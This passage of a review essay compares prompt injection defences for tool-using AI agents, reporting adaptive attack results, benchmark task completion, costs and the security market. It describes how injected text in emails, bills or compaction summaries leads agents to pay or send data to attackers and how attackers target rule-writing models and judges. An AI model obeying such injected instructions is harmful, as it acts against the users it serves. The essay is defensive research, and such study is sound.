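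A company gains a little protection if real attackers know less about its defences than these researchers did. The automated attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence, compared with 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. The study also allowed large amounts of computing, because it tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. A filter that forces attackers to use more computing may still be worth having, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can block unsophisticated attacks.

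The three training defences trained models mostly on fixed or weak attacks. In image recognition research, training has given meaningful protection only when the attacks improved during training, and only against the kinds of attack included. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red is much closer to that method, so the 96% for Meta SecAlign is poor evidence about GPT-6 Astra. It is still a good reason to distrust any model's score on attacks it has trained against.

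Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion five months earlier in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*. The developers of StruQ and SecAlign had measured success mainly with one injection, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. Jia and colleagues used varied tasks and an optimised attack adapted to each defence. On a scale where 1 means complete success, the attack scored 1.00 against StruQ on both benchmarks, and 0.46 and 0.88 against SecAlign. It needed access to the model's internal weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Jia and colleagues also tested Attention Tracker, a detector that missed none of the standard injections on one benchmark but 96% of the adapted ones.

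Adapting an attack doesn't always make it stronger. When Jia and colleagues adapted a hand-written attack to SecAlign, the attack's score on one benchmark fell from 0.06 to 0.04. If they had stopped there, SecAlign would have appeared to survive an adaptive test, but the optimised attack scored 0.46 on the same benchmark.

### Progent on a small open model

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which enforces rules outside the model, unlike the defences in the two studies above. It checks each tool call against a list of rules that a language model writes for the task.

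They ran AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a single graphics processor. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three simulated workplaces (the bank, the Slack workspace and the office) and paired them with every attacker goal. They left out the travel agency because the model got stuck in very long loops there. They compared an undefended agent with one protected by Progent, first under AgentDojo's standard attack and then under an attack they had written by hand for Progent.

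Narisetty and colleagues attacked the model that writes Progent's rules. Progent could widen the rules as the agent worked, so an attacker who manipulated that model could get a harmful call permitted without defeating the code that checks the calls. They ran the whole study three times and averaged the attack success rates.

| Workplace | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
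|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the average attack success rate by about a factor of six, and the adaptive attack didn't raise it. But the office tasks can't be used to judge Progent, because no attack on them worked even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues checked one office task and found that the agent had read the injection, ignored it and answered the user's question. Without the office tasks, the average success rate is about 39% with no defence, 6% with Progent and 4% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

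The apparent fall from 4.2% to 2.6% also means little. Over the three runs, the bank and Slack percentages correspond to 17 successes in 336 attempts with the standard attack and 13 in 336 with the adaptive one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the changes meant to persuade the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the 2.6% is partly due to a weak attack, as with the hand-written attack on SecAlign.

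The paper acknowledges other limits. The study used one weak model, both to run the agent and to write the rules, and one attack template. The attack wasn't optimised, and the study didn't test an attack that used only actions the rules already allowed. The three runs on the same 24 user tasks gave very similar results, which shows that the result is repeatable but not that it would hold for other tasks.

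Progent's developers had run their own adaptive tests with GPT-4o, in which roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of attacks succeeded. An independent team got similar figures with a different model, which is reassuring. But developers' own adaptive tests have a poor record in image recognition, where a 2020 study broke 13 defences that had passed such tests.

### Stronger tests of rules outside the model

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an automated attacker. For each attacker goal, a language model has six rounds to write an injection and try to improve it based on how many agents it fooled. The model has information on what kinds of defence exist, but not on which one the agent uses.

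The tests used 389 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from AgentDojo's bank, Slack workspace and travel agency, and five models. The table gives results for six of the defences and for an undefended agent. DataFilter is a model that removes injected instructions from tool results. DRIFT plans the agent's tool calls from the user's request, but also uses a model to judge what happens during the task.

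| Defence | Standard attack, GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive attack, GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive attack, range over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 1.8% to 52.4% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 0.8% to 28.0% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 1.5% to 33.4% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% | 1.3% to 15.4% |
| DRIFT (plan and model judge) | 2.6% | 6.4% | 1.0% to 9.0% |
| Progent (rules) | 8.2% | 7.7% | 0.5% to 7.7% |
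| CaMeL (data tracking and rules) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% to 1.8% |

PIGuard did as well as CaMeL and better than Progent on the static test, but worse than Progent after the attacker had adapted for six rounds. This comparison is the best evidence so far that rules outside the model hold up better than filters, because all the defences faced the same attacker on the same tasks.

The last column also supports the case for improving the model instead. An undefended agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed only 1.8% of the adaptive attacks, which left little for any defence to stop. Each of these filters on GPT-4o-mini let through a far larger share.

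This attacker was still relatively weak. PIGuard let through 28% of its attacks, compared with 71% when Nasr and colleagues used more computing and gave their attacker the filter's scores. Doubling the number of rounds raised the 28% only to 30.8%. When Ma and colleagues showed their attacker the filter's scores, its success rate fell to 23.4%, because it concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote text that was less persuasive to the agent.

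The figures for Progent and DRIFT are probably too low for another reason. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against a cheaper helper model, then measured them with GPT-4o in that role. An attacker who developed them with GPT-4o as the helper might do better. They also ran each test only once, so small differences between defences mean little.

CaMeL's zero attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini has a different weakness, because the agent completed only 26% of its ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 67% without it. An agent that often fails gives an attacker fewer chances. The result on GPT-5.4-mini is more convincing, because the agent completed 53% of its tasks with CaMeL and attacks still succeeded only 1.8% of the time. That rate was the same for the standard and adaptive attacks, and all the successful attacks were in the travel agency. This suggests CaMeL's policies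 permitted those outcomes, however the attacker worded the request.

*AgentDyn* tests defences with harder tasks rather than a stronger attacker. Its 60 user tasks cover shopping, managing code on GitHub and daily life, and all of them require the agent to change its plan as it works and to follow some helpful instructions it finds on the way. Li and colleagues used one fixed attack template, so this is a static test. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 37.8% of the time without a defence, 27.2% with PromptGuard 2, 1.7% with Progent and 0% with CaMeL. CaMeL's result isn't evidence of security, because it didn't complete any of the tasks.

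Meta SecAlign's measured attack success rate depends heavily on the test. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% of the time on AgentDyn's harder tasks. In the adaptive test by Nasr and colleagues, which used AgentDojo's tasks, attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

Ma and colleagues also ran their adaptive attacker on AgentDyn, but left out CaMeL because it would have needed extensive new policies. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks on Progent succeeded 12.7% of the time overall and 28.5% on the daily-life tasks. The standard attack had succeeded slightly more often, at 15.2% overall and 31.0% on the daily-life tasks, so adaptation wasn't the reason Progent did worse here than on AgentDojo. Progent's rules were presumably already letting harmful calls through, so the attacker didn't need better wording.

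### Are fixed rules a harder target than a classifier?

Narisetty and colleagues argue that fixed rules are plausibly harder to beat than classifiers. To beat a classifier, an attacker has to find text that it wrongly scores as safe, and can try endless variations. A fixed rule about recipients gives the same result whatever the email says, so the attacker has to find something harmful that the rule permits.

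Let *A* be the set of actions the rules permit and *H* the set of actions that would harm the user. If the software checks every action correctly, an attack can succeed only through an action in

*A* ∩ *H*.

Rewording an injection changes neither set. If the email assistant may write only to the colleague, no injection can make it send the sales figures directly to an outside address. If it may write to anyone in the company, the attacker needs access to a company mailbox. If it may write to anyone, the rule about recipients gives no protection, and the outcome depends on whether the model obeys the injection.

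An attack's success rate depends on how often the model attempts the harmful action and how often the rules then permit it. A better attack can push the rate of attempts towards 100%. The rate at which attempts are permitted depends on the rules, and we can estimate it roughly by dividing the success rate with the defence by the success rate without it.

| Test of Progent | Without Progent | With Progent | Share that got past Progent |
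|---|---|---|---|
| Narisetty and colleagues, bank, standard attack | 19.0% | 1.9% | 10% |
| Narisetty and colleagues, Slack, standard attack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 19% |
| Ma and colleagues, AgentDojo, adaptive attack | 52.4% | 7.7% | 15% |
| Ma and colleagues, daily-life tasks, adaptive attack | 90.5% | 28.5% | 31% |

On the bank tasks, Progent let through about a tenth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which left an attack success rate of 1.9%. If an attacker could fool the model every time and Progent kept letting through the same share, the rate would be about 10%. This estimate is rough, since the attacks that fool a weak model may not be typical of the rest. But it explains how attacks can succeed rarely in one test and much more often in another without anyone having found a clever way around the defence.

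How much the user leaves open matters as well. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups. Some requests specify everything, such as a change to a given address. Others name the action but leave the details to a document, such as paying a bill. A few leave the action itself to a document, such as doing everything on a to-do list. For GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded at these rates:

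| What the user's request specifies | PIGuard | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| The action and all its details | 17.3% | 3.1% |
| The action but not all its details | 31.1% | 10.1% |
| Neither | 54.2% | 8.3% |

PIGuard did worst when the user delegated the most. In those tasks an attacker's text can pass for ordinary content, so a filter has little to recognise. Progent didn't show the same steady rise, partly because its rules for many of the open-ended tasks only let the agent read. The last row covers only 24 pairs, so Progent's 8.3% represents two successes. Still, the jump from 3.1% to 10.1% is what the argument about *A* and *H* would predict. If a bill determines who gets paid, a rule that lets the agent pay the bill may also let it pay an attacker who has changed the bill.

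The argument is also weaker where a model or a person influences the decision. The code that enforces a decision may be hard to fool, but an attacker can try to influence the decision before it reaches the code. DRIFT's judge is a model, and adapting the attacks more than doubled their success rate against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent's rules come from a model, and users can approve a request they should have refused.

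An attacker may also find a route that the designers didn't expect. CaMeL depends on keeping untrusted text away from the model that writes the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gives an example from a system of several agents, where an email agent's planning model reads an injected instruction directly, so the attacker can change the plan and steal private data. CaMeL's original design was for a single agent, so the example doesn't refute it, but it shows that a guarantee for one agent may not cover a group of them.

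*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests asking "what authority can untrusted content cause to be exercised", as well as whether a defence can block that content. The first question seems the right one for comparing these systems. On present evidence, CaMeL leaves an attacker very little authority in tasks with good policies, while Progent leaves more, and the amount varies a lot between sets of tasks.

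### A test that would settle the matter

Each failed attack on Progent and CaMeL may have failed because the rules stopped the harmful action or because the attack didn't get the model to attempt it. A better test would rule out the second explanation by assuming that the attacker already controls the model.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes an attacker who knows the defence in its threat model. The compromised model follows every injected instruction, tries every variation of every attack in a library, and floods the user with approval requests. The defence fails if the agent takes any consequential action that the user's request did not authorise. A separate judge decides whether this has happened, without consulting the defence.

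A library of attacks is still a fixed list, and this threat model excludes covert channels and any tampering with the component that tracks where data came from. Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol that would address some of these gaps. Its attacker knows the rules and optimises against them, and can try to corrupt the provenance labels, trick the user into approving an action, or leak information indirectly. They would test several defences, including Progent and CaMeL, and report how many tasks the agent completes and how often it asks for approval. The approval figure matters because a defence could otherwise score well by passing every difficult decision to the user.

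I would add two requirements from the other studies. Both people and software should attack the system, since the contestants beat challenges that automated search could not. Results should also be reported separately by how much each request leaves the agent to decide, because an average over mostly simple tasks could hide a high failure rate on the rest.

If attacks still almost never succeeded and the agent did most of its work, that would be strong evidence that rules outside the model are better than filters, and not just less thoroughly tested. If attacks often succeeded, the researchers would need to check whether the enforcement code had failed or had correctly applied a rule that allowed too much, because better code would only fix a failure in the code.

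The test would also need realistic rules. FIDES's developers used the benchmark's attacks to decide which data to label as untrusted, but a company can't do that for attacks it hasn't seen. The people who write the test's rules should therefore not know which attacks are coming, and should have about as much time as a company would give them.

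## What enforcement costs and who writes the rules

A company has little reason to write rules that keep its agent from doing its job. The best-known measurement of this effect is for CaMeL running on OpenAI's o3 model. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so a company paying by the token would pay almost three times as much.

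### FIDES and Progent on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent that had to obey the same policy checks and so could do little after reading outside data. They report that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. An agent without checks completed far more tasks than FIDES or the basic agent. These results are averages across AgentDojo's four workplaces, with no attacks.

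| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, checks off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| Basic agent, checks on | 41.9% | 44.4% |

Part of the loss comes from hiding untrusted data in variables, because the model then has to work without seeing it. GPT-4o sometimes confused the variables' names or didn't query them when it needed to. Even with the checks off, its task completion rate was 24 points lower than the basic agent's, while o1's was only 6 points lower. Turning on the checks lowered the rate by another 11 points with GPT-4o and 17 with o1.

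Costa and colleagues reply that better models narrow the gap, which is true of the errors with variables. A better model could also avoid some blocks. In one Slack task, GPT-4o fetched a list of channels although the user had already named the right one, and reading the list needlessly made the context untrusted. But GPT-4o failed mostly on tasks that the policy was meant to stop, such as reading a file and making the payment it describes. A better model won't complete those tasks unless somebody changes the policy or the labels.

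Progent seems to interfere less with an agent's work. Shi and colleagues report that it maintained GPT-4o's completion rate on AgentDojo, but their setup allowed harmless read-only tools in advance and approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. If a company refused expansions, some tasks would go unfinished, and having people review each expansion would take time.

### Tasks that need a new plan along the way

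AgentDojo favours defences that fix a plan early. According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, compared with all 60 in their own benchmark, AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks also average 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. In one kind of task, the agent discovers partway through that it needs a one-time code from the user's inbox. The table gives completion rates on AgentDyn without attacks.

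| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 60.0% | 58.3% | 56.7% |

CaMeL completed no tasks because it had to write the whole program in advance. With so many tools to cover, the model that writes Progent's rules often assigned the wrong permissions, and the errors built up until the agent had lost access to almost every useful tool.

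Filters also interfere with legitimate tasks. PIGuard often mistook helpful instructions for attacks. PromptGuard 2 did well without attacks, but under attack GPT-4o's completion rate fell to 21% because the filter discards the whole tool result when it detects an injection.

These results probably overstate how much enforcement keeps agents from completing tasks. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, although a real user could have approved a new step. CaMeL would need extensive new policies for AgentDyn, as Ma and colleagues note, so its score of zero may partly reflect missing policies. Three of AgentDyn's developers, including Li, also worked on DRIFT, which did best of the three enforcement systems in the table.

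*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) argues that current benchmarks can't fairly compare plan-first defences with ordinary agents. In some tasks a fixed plan makes the injection irrelevant, and in others it keeps the agent from seeing information it needs. A fair test would use tasks where both security and success depend on what the agent reads. The problem is common, since Wang and colleagues found that 34 of 41 defences could not support tasks in which the user lets another source decide what to do.

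### Tokens and time

Token use varies widely between designs. *CapLite* (2026) compared its defence for small models with four others on 15 models. CaMeL completed about as many tasks as CapLite under attack but used 5.5 times as many tokens. Progent's completion rate was 11.6 points higher than CapLite's, but it used 3.7 times as many tokens. Progent also let 676 attacks through, whereas CaMeL let through 20 out of 13,935 and CapLite none.

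CaMeL can also be slow. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL took 10 to 100 times as long as an undefended agent. The undefended agents needed roughly 10 to 14 seconds per task, so CaMeL would need at least a couple of minutes. That may be acceptable for a report that runs overnight, but not for live customer chat.

The code that enforces a rule adds very little overhead. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, which works at the operating-system level and can stop a single process or network connection. Argus took about 21 milliseconds to start and reduced task completion by an average of 0.7 percentage points across four models. The reduction was small because an agent could detect that one step had failed and try another. The main burdens of the other designs are the extra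 model calls and the tasks that the rules block.

### Who decides that the colleague may receive the figures

Before the email assistant can send the sales figures, somebody has to decide that the colleague is an allowed recipient. A developer could decide this months in advance, the user could decide it when making the request, or a model could infer it from the request.

| Who writes the rule | Example | Main risk |
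|---|---|---|
| Developer or company | The assistant may send only to company addresses | The rule is too broad for this task, but too narrow for an email to a customer |
| User | The assistant may send to this colleague | The user approves a wrong address or makes a vague request |
| Model | The assistant may send one email, to the address in the request | The model misreads the task and allows too much or too little |

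A developer can test a rule before anyone relies on it, but has to write it without knowing the task. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues assigned one of three policies to each of 27 tools. That is manageable for a benchmark, but a company would have to do the same for every new tool it connected, and check that the old rules were still right. Salesforce's expired domain shows the risk of leaving old rules unchecked.

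The user knows which colleague is meant, so the user can set a much narrower rule. In Shi and colleagues' tests, no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. But they assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would never, for example, let the agent send money to just anyone, and real users get tired of approval requests.

Progent uses a model to write its rules because a model can write narrow ones for every request without tiring. A model can also make mistakes that no person sees. *CapLite* concludes that defences whose models write their own plans or rules complete more tasks but also let more attacks through.

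People and models can share the work of writing rules. Progent lets a company, a developer and a user each set permanent rules in order of priority, and a model then writes the rules for the task within those limits. For example, the company could forbid all email to outside addresses, and the model could narrow the permission to one colleague. If the model made a mistake, the email might go to the wrong employee, but it would stay inside the company.

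### When the address comes from a message

The decision is harder if the user asks the agent to send the figures to "the address my colleague gave this morning", because an attacker may have written the message containing that address.

The assistant could ask the user to confirm the address, or ignore the address in the message and use the one in the company directory. It could also check who sent the message. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so a system could trust that field without trusting the rest of the email. Conflux, the design by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, would check whether the colleague has permission to take the same action. All of these checks use information from outside the message's text.

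Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a limit on what software can do with the text alone. Let *p*_L be the chance that the software accepts an address from a legitimate message, and *p*_A the chance that it accepts one from a forged message. Then

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A),

where *P*_L and *P*_A are the probability distributions of everything the software reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how well any test could tell the two cases apart. It runs from 0, if they look identical, to 1, if no test would ever need to confuse them.

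If the distance is 0.2, software that accepts 95% of genuine addresses must also accept at least 75% of forged ones. If an attacker copies the style of genuine messages perfectly, the software accepts forged and genuine ones equally often. A better model has the same limit unless it also receives reliable information about who wrote the message.

### When software shortens the agent's context

Even a clear decision by the user can get lost during a long task. A model can process only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation nears the limit, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. This is called compaction.

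Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted a model's summary of the conversation as a user message. Progent generates its rules from the latest user message, so after compaction it would treat that summary as the user's own words.

Progent normally writes its initial rules once per session, which would keep the summary out of them. But in sessions with two requests, agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 cases when the rules were based only on the first request, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent wrote new rules for each request. Fei and colleagues therefore had Progent write new rules for each request.

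The main tests used AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and summariser and GPT-4o as the model that writes the rules. In one example, a user asked a banking agent about the month's spending, and a transaction contained an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocked the payment. The summary produced during compaction then listed the payment as unfinished work, and Progent's new rules allowed a transfer to the attacker's account. Across 100 pairs of tasks and attacks, 31 attacks succeeded after compaction on an agent with Progent, compared with 33 on an undefended agent.

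Newer models were better at recognising injected instructions. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that mentioned it. They rarely flagged it when the attacker supplied a plausible account number without an instruction to pay it.

Another test checked whether the user's choice of account would survive compaction. The user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from an attacker and listed a different account. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When GPT-4o wrote the rules from the summary, they allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When GPT-5.5 wrote them, they allowed it in 59% of cases. Rules based on the user's own messages never allowed it.

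A summary can also lose a restriction by leaving out a detail. Fei and colleagues examined 410 sets of banking rules based on summaries that had omitted the attacker's account number. Of these, 78 still allowed the attacker's transfer, typically because they no longer limited who could receive money.

In their solution, the agent reads the summary, while the rule-writing model receives an exact copy of everything the user has written. Each message gets a cryptographic tag when it arrives, and ordinary code checks that the list of messages is complete and in order. If a check fails, Progent permits nothing, so an attacker who tampers with the list can stop the agent but can't give it new permissions. The table shows the results for 40 attacked tasks.

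| Text used to write the rules | What the agent read | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| User's own messages | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| User's own messages | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| Original request | Full conversation, no compaction | 2 | 27 |

The checks take less than half a millisecond per request, and the agent completed more tasks with them than without. Much of the remaining loss seems to come from compaction itself, since the agent did best with the full conversation. The tests replayed benchmark sessions, so the method still needs a trial in a working product. The method can't help when the user relies on a document to supply the account number, because the number isn't in the user's messages.

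OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex's action reviewer on 15 October 2026, labelling summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues found that a filter based on the same idea worked as well as their method within a single running program, but the filter failed when an attacker could replay old messages through files the agent could edit.

### Does restriction defeat the purpose?

Some people in the security industry think restricting agents is a losing strategy. They argue that an agent becomes more useful as it gets more context, so heavy restrictions make it useless. A security chief might prefer a restricted agent, they say, but the company bought the agent to get work done. They also doubt that anyone can write detailed rules for every situation, and cite the popularity of coding agents as evidence that companies already choose productivity over a theoretical lockdown. They prefer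 products that let agents use as much context as possible and judge the intent and outcome of their actions.

Defenders of enforcement can reply that limiting what an agent may do is different from limiting what it may read. FIDES lets an assistant summarise every message in the inbox but restricts what those messages can make it do. Conflux lets an agent act on an authorised colleague's report. It relies on existing permissions, so nobody has to write separate rules for the agent. But Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge that Conflux can block legitimate tasks, and they make no claim about how many tasks an agent would complete under it.

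The objection is still partly right, because reading and acting are connected in these designs. Under Conflux, each additional author whose text influences the agent can only reduce what the agent may do. FIDES weakens this connection by hiding data in variables but, as described above, this reduces the number of tasks it completes. The popularity of coding agents is weaker evidence, because it shows that companies will accept risk in return for productivity, but not that sensible limits would have greatly reduced that productivity.

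Schulhoff, who ran a large prompt injection contest, recommends CaMeL in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* but objects that it may not stop attacks that use only the permissions a task requires. Schulhoff describes CaMeL as choosing permissions from the user's request. If the user wants only a summary of recent emails, the agent gets permission to read them and can't leak anything by sending mail. If the user wants it to read today's emails and forward the operational ones to a chief of staff, it needs permission to read and send, and Schulhoff says an injected email could then make it forward messages to an attacker.

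On 10 February 2026, Schulhoff added a note calling this description a "mischaracterization" and saying that such an attack doesn't work against CaMeL. CaMeL does more than switch tools on and off. In the forwarding example, the user's request would fix the recipient before the agent opened any email. An injected message might cause an email to be wrongly classified as operational, but that email would go to the chief of staff, not the attacker.

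Schulhoff also argued that detailed permissions would be too complex for most engineering teams, and that nobody can always predict which permissions a task will need. The correction doesn't address either point, and CaMeL's results on AgentDyn support the second.

### Which work can bear the cost

The cost of enforcement depends heavily on how often the agent must take direction from what it reads. The table compares a basic agent with FIDES, both using o1.

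| Workplace | Tasks where actions depend on what the agent reads | Basic agent, no checks | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Bank | 44% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 43% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

The office result may be slightly better than it would otherwise have been, because Costa and colleagues tuned their instructions to the model on office tasks. Even so, the difference between losing 6 points on office tasks and 40 on banking tasks is large.

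Enforcement therefore suits work where the user names the action and the recipient, and outside text only supplies content. Good examples are sending a weekly report to a fixed list and sorting invoices for the accounts department. The extra tokens and minutes matter less if the work runs overnight or if one mistake could cost thousands of pounds.

It is much less suited to open-ended work. A shopping agent may have to follow a website's login instructions, and a coding agent has to follow a project's configuration files. For a coding agent, a sandbox is often a less restrictive form of enforcement, because the agent can change its plan freely inside it. A bank's agent that pays whatever bills arrive is harder to secure, because its job is to act on outside documents and its payments have to leave the sandbox. The bank could limit payments to known suppliers and ask a person about the rest,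 but that person would need time to check them.

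## Why security products concentrate on scanning text

A bank can buy a ready-made content filter for its agent, but it has to work out for itself what limits to put on the agent's payments. People who favour such limits often complain that the security market focuses too much on filters. This complaint fits the products on sale in 2025 better than those on sale now, and there is little evidence that it fits what companies use.

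### How far the claim is true

Schulhoff says that most of the AI security industry sells automated red-teaming and guardrails (content filters), but supports this with a market map rather than a count. Schulhoff also competes with these firms by selling red-teaming courses, private red-teaming and security advice.

A later list partly supports the claim. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), which a filter vendor keeps up to date, covered 457 vendors in 14 overlapping categories on 14 October 2026. Of the first 16 vendors in alphabetical order, ten appear under red-teaming, runtime guardrails or both. The other six sell identity products or gateways for agents' tool calls. The sample is small and over-represents companies with "agent" in their names, which come early in the alphabet.

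The categories also give only a rough idea of what a product does. AariaSec appears under runtime guardrails but stores no text from prompts or answers. Its product learns which tools each agent normally uses, when it uses them and where it sends data, then flags changes. It also blocks destructive tool calls by default.

In *Best AI agent security and governance tools for 2026*, Baran (2026) divides the market into seven layers, of which only prompt security and guardrails deal mainly with text. Baran says most security investment for agents goes into prompts and outputs, but gives no figure. Baran also describes authorisation as the layer most companies skip, but the article appeared on the website of Cerbos, which sells authorisation software.

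Buyer demand is a useful check on these lists. Sagetap's *How AI Reshaped Enterprise Security Demand in H1 2026* (2026) analysed more than 100 AI security projects that security leaders opened on the company's marketplace in the first half of the year. Of these, 36% were for securing agents, 35% were for controlling employees' use of AI, and only 15% were for protecting AI applications from prompt injection, abuse and unsafe outputs, the category closest to the market Schulhoff describes. Some of the projects on employees' use also involve scanning text for confidential data, so the true share for text scanning is higher than 15%.

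Few of these projects had led to a sale. Sagetap lists seven trials and one purchase in AI security. The buyer was a software company that wanted to control what data reached outside models and to put guardrails around AI-assisted programming.

BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) surveyed 70 security practitioners in March 2026 about the controls they were using for AI systems and agents. About 16% were using prompt injection detection, and 13% were using governance for non-human identities (accounts that belong to software). The difference, roughly 11 respondents against nine, is too small to be meaningful. A larger share, 31%, were using a more traditional control, managing secrets and regularly replacing access tokens. Vendors may have concentrated on filters, but most customers in this small sample hadn't yet deployed them.

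### Products that already scanned text

Filters had a head start because security companies already sold similar products. A web application firewall scans requests to a website for signs of an attack. Data-loss prevention (DLP) tools scan outgoing messages and uploads for confidential material.

In *AI Security Market Report*, Berthoty (2025) reviewed AI security vendors as of June 2025 and found that almost all of those offering a single platform had started by monitoring employees, typically with a browser plug-in that detected confidential data being sent to a chatbot. They later extended their detection to the AI applications their customers were building.

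According to this well-documented history, only some filters began as a response to harmful speech by chatbots. ActiveFence, founded in 2018, detected hate speech, disinformation and fraud before it moved into AI security and began renaming itself Alice. It is one of the two vendors mentioned earlier that ranked their own filters first. Many other companies started with leaks of confidential data. Both problems occur in text, so companies working on either one built products that scan it.

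Permission rules would have had little to restrict in the first AI applications, many of which Berthoty describes as basic chat interfaces with no access to sensitive systems or data.

It is less certain that customers choose filters because they resemble firewalls and DLP tools. That explanation is an inference, and security staff are just as familiar with permissions, having managed employees' accounts and roles for decades. Among the 302 security chiefs in BCG's full survey, 47% expected to spend more on DLP in 2026 and 46% on identity and access management. Familiarity helps explain why vendors had filters ready to sell, but not why customers would prefer them to permissions.

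### Why a proxy for rules is harder to sell

A company can put a filter in front of an agent without changing the agent's code. Berthoty lists browser plug-ins, network proxies and software kits as the main ways vendors deliver their products, and only the kits require developers to change their applications. Trace3, a technology reseller, reports in *Signals in Startup City* that most early products for governing AI came as proxies, gateways and API integrations.

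But a proxy can enforce rules too. Progent can run as one, and companies now sell or give away products with a similar design. According to Prompt Security's map, aggrete is an open-source proxy that sits between an agent and services such as Slack and GitHub, and checks every tool call against a written policy. It also tracks earlier calls, so it can stop an agent from sending data out after reading untrusted content, much as Meta's Rule of Two would require. Aembit's gateway, which needs no added code in the agent, decides on each request using both the agent's identity and the user's, and exchanges the agent's credentials for short-lived ones. These descriptions explain what the products are for, but aren't evidence of how well they work.

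Both kinds of proxy miss anything that doesn't pass through them. This matters more as employees install agents on their own computers. At the 2026 Black Hat security conference, Trace3 saw vendors moving their products onto those computers.

Easy installation therefore can't fully explain why filters are so common. The larger difference is the work that remains after installation. A filter comes already trained to recognise attacks, so it can start flagging text on the first day. A proxy that enforces rules can't protect the email assistant until somebody decides whom the assistant may write to. The vendor can't make that decision in advance because it differs for every agent.

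In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a company that sells network segmentation, says companies find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt the work that made it useful. They plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio benefits from this argument, but the argument fits the previous section's evidence that good rules are hard to write.

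Vendors are trying to make authorisation rules easier to write. Cerbos's product first records what agents do, so that a company can base its rules on the record. Suppose the email assistant writes to 40 addresses in its first month. The company could allow those 40 and block the rest. This would save a lot of work, but it would block the first email to a new customer. If a prompt injection had made the assistant email an attacker during that month, the attacker's address would also be allowed.

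The difference probably also affects vendors' costs, though this is an inference. A filter company can train one classifier and sell it to thousands of customers. A company that sells a policy engine can reuse the engine, but each customer needs its own rules and may need help writing them.

### Catch rates as advertising

Schulhoff notes that some guardrail vendors promise to catch 99% of attacks. Such a number is easy to advertise and easy for buyers to compare with a competitor's. Vendors clearly use these numbers, but we can only infer how much they influence sales.

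Rules have no comparable number that applies to every customer. Progent's and FIDES's attack success rates on AgentDojo depend on the rules and labels for AgentDojo's tools. A company with different tools would need different rules and could get a very different result. Liu's tests showed that filters' catch rates don't carry over well between agents either, but advertising a single rate hides this.

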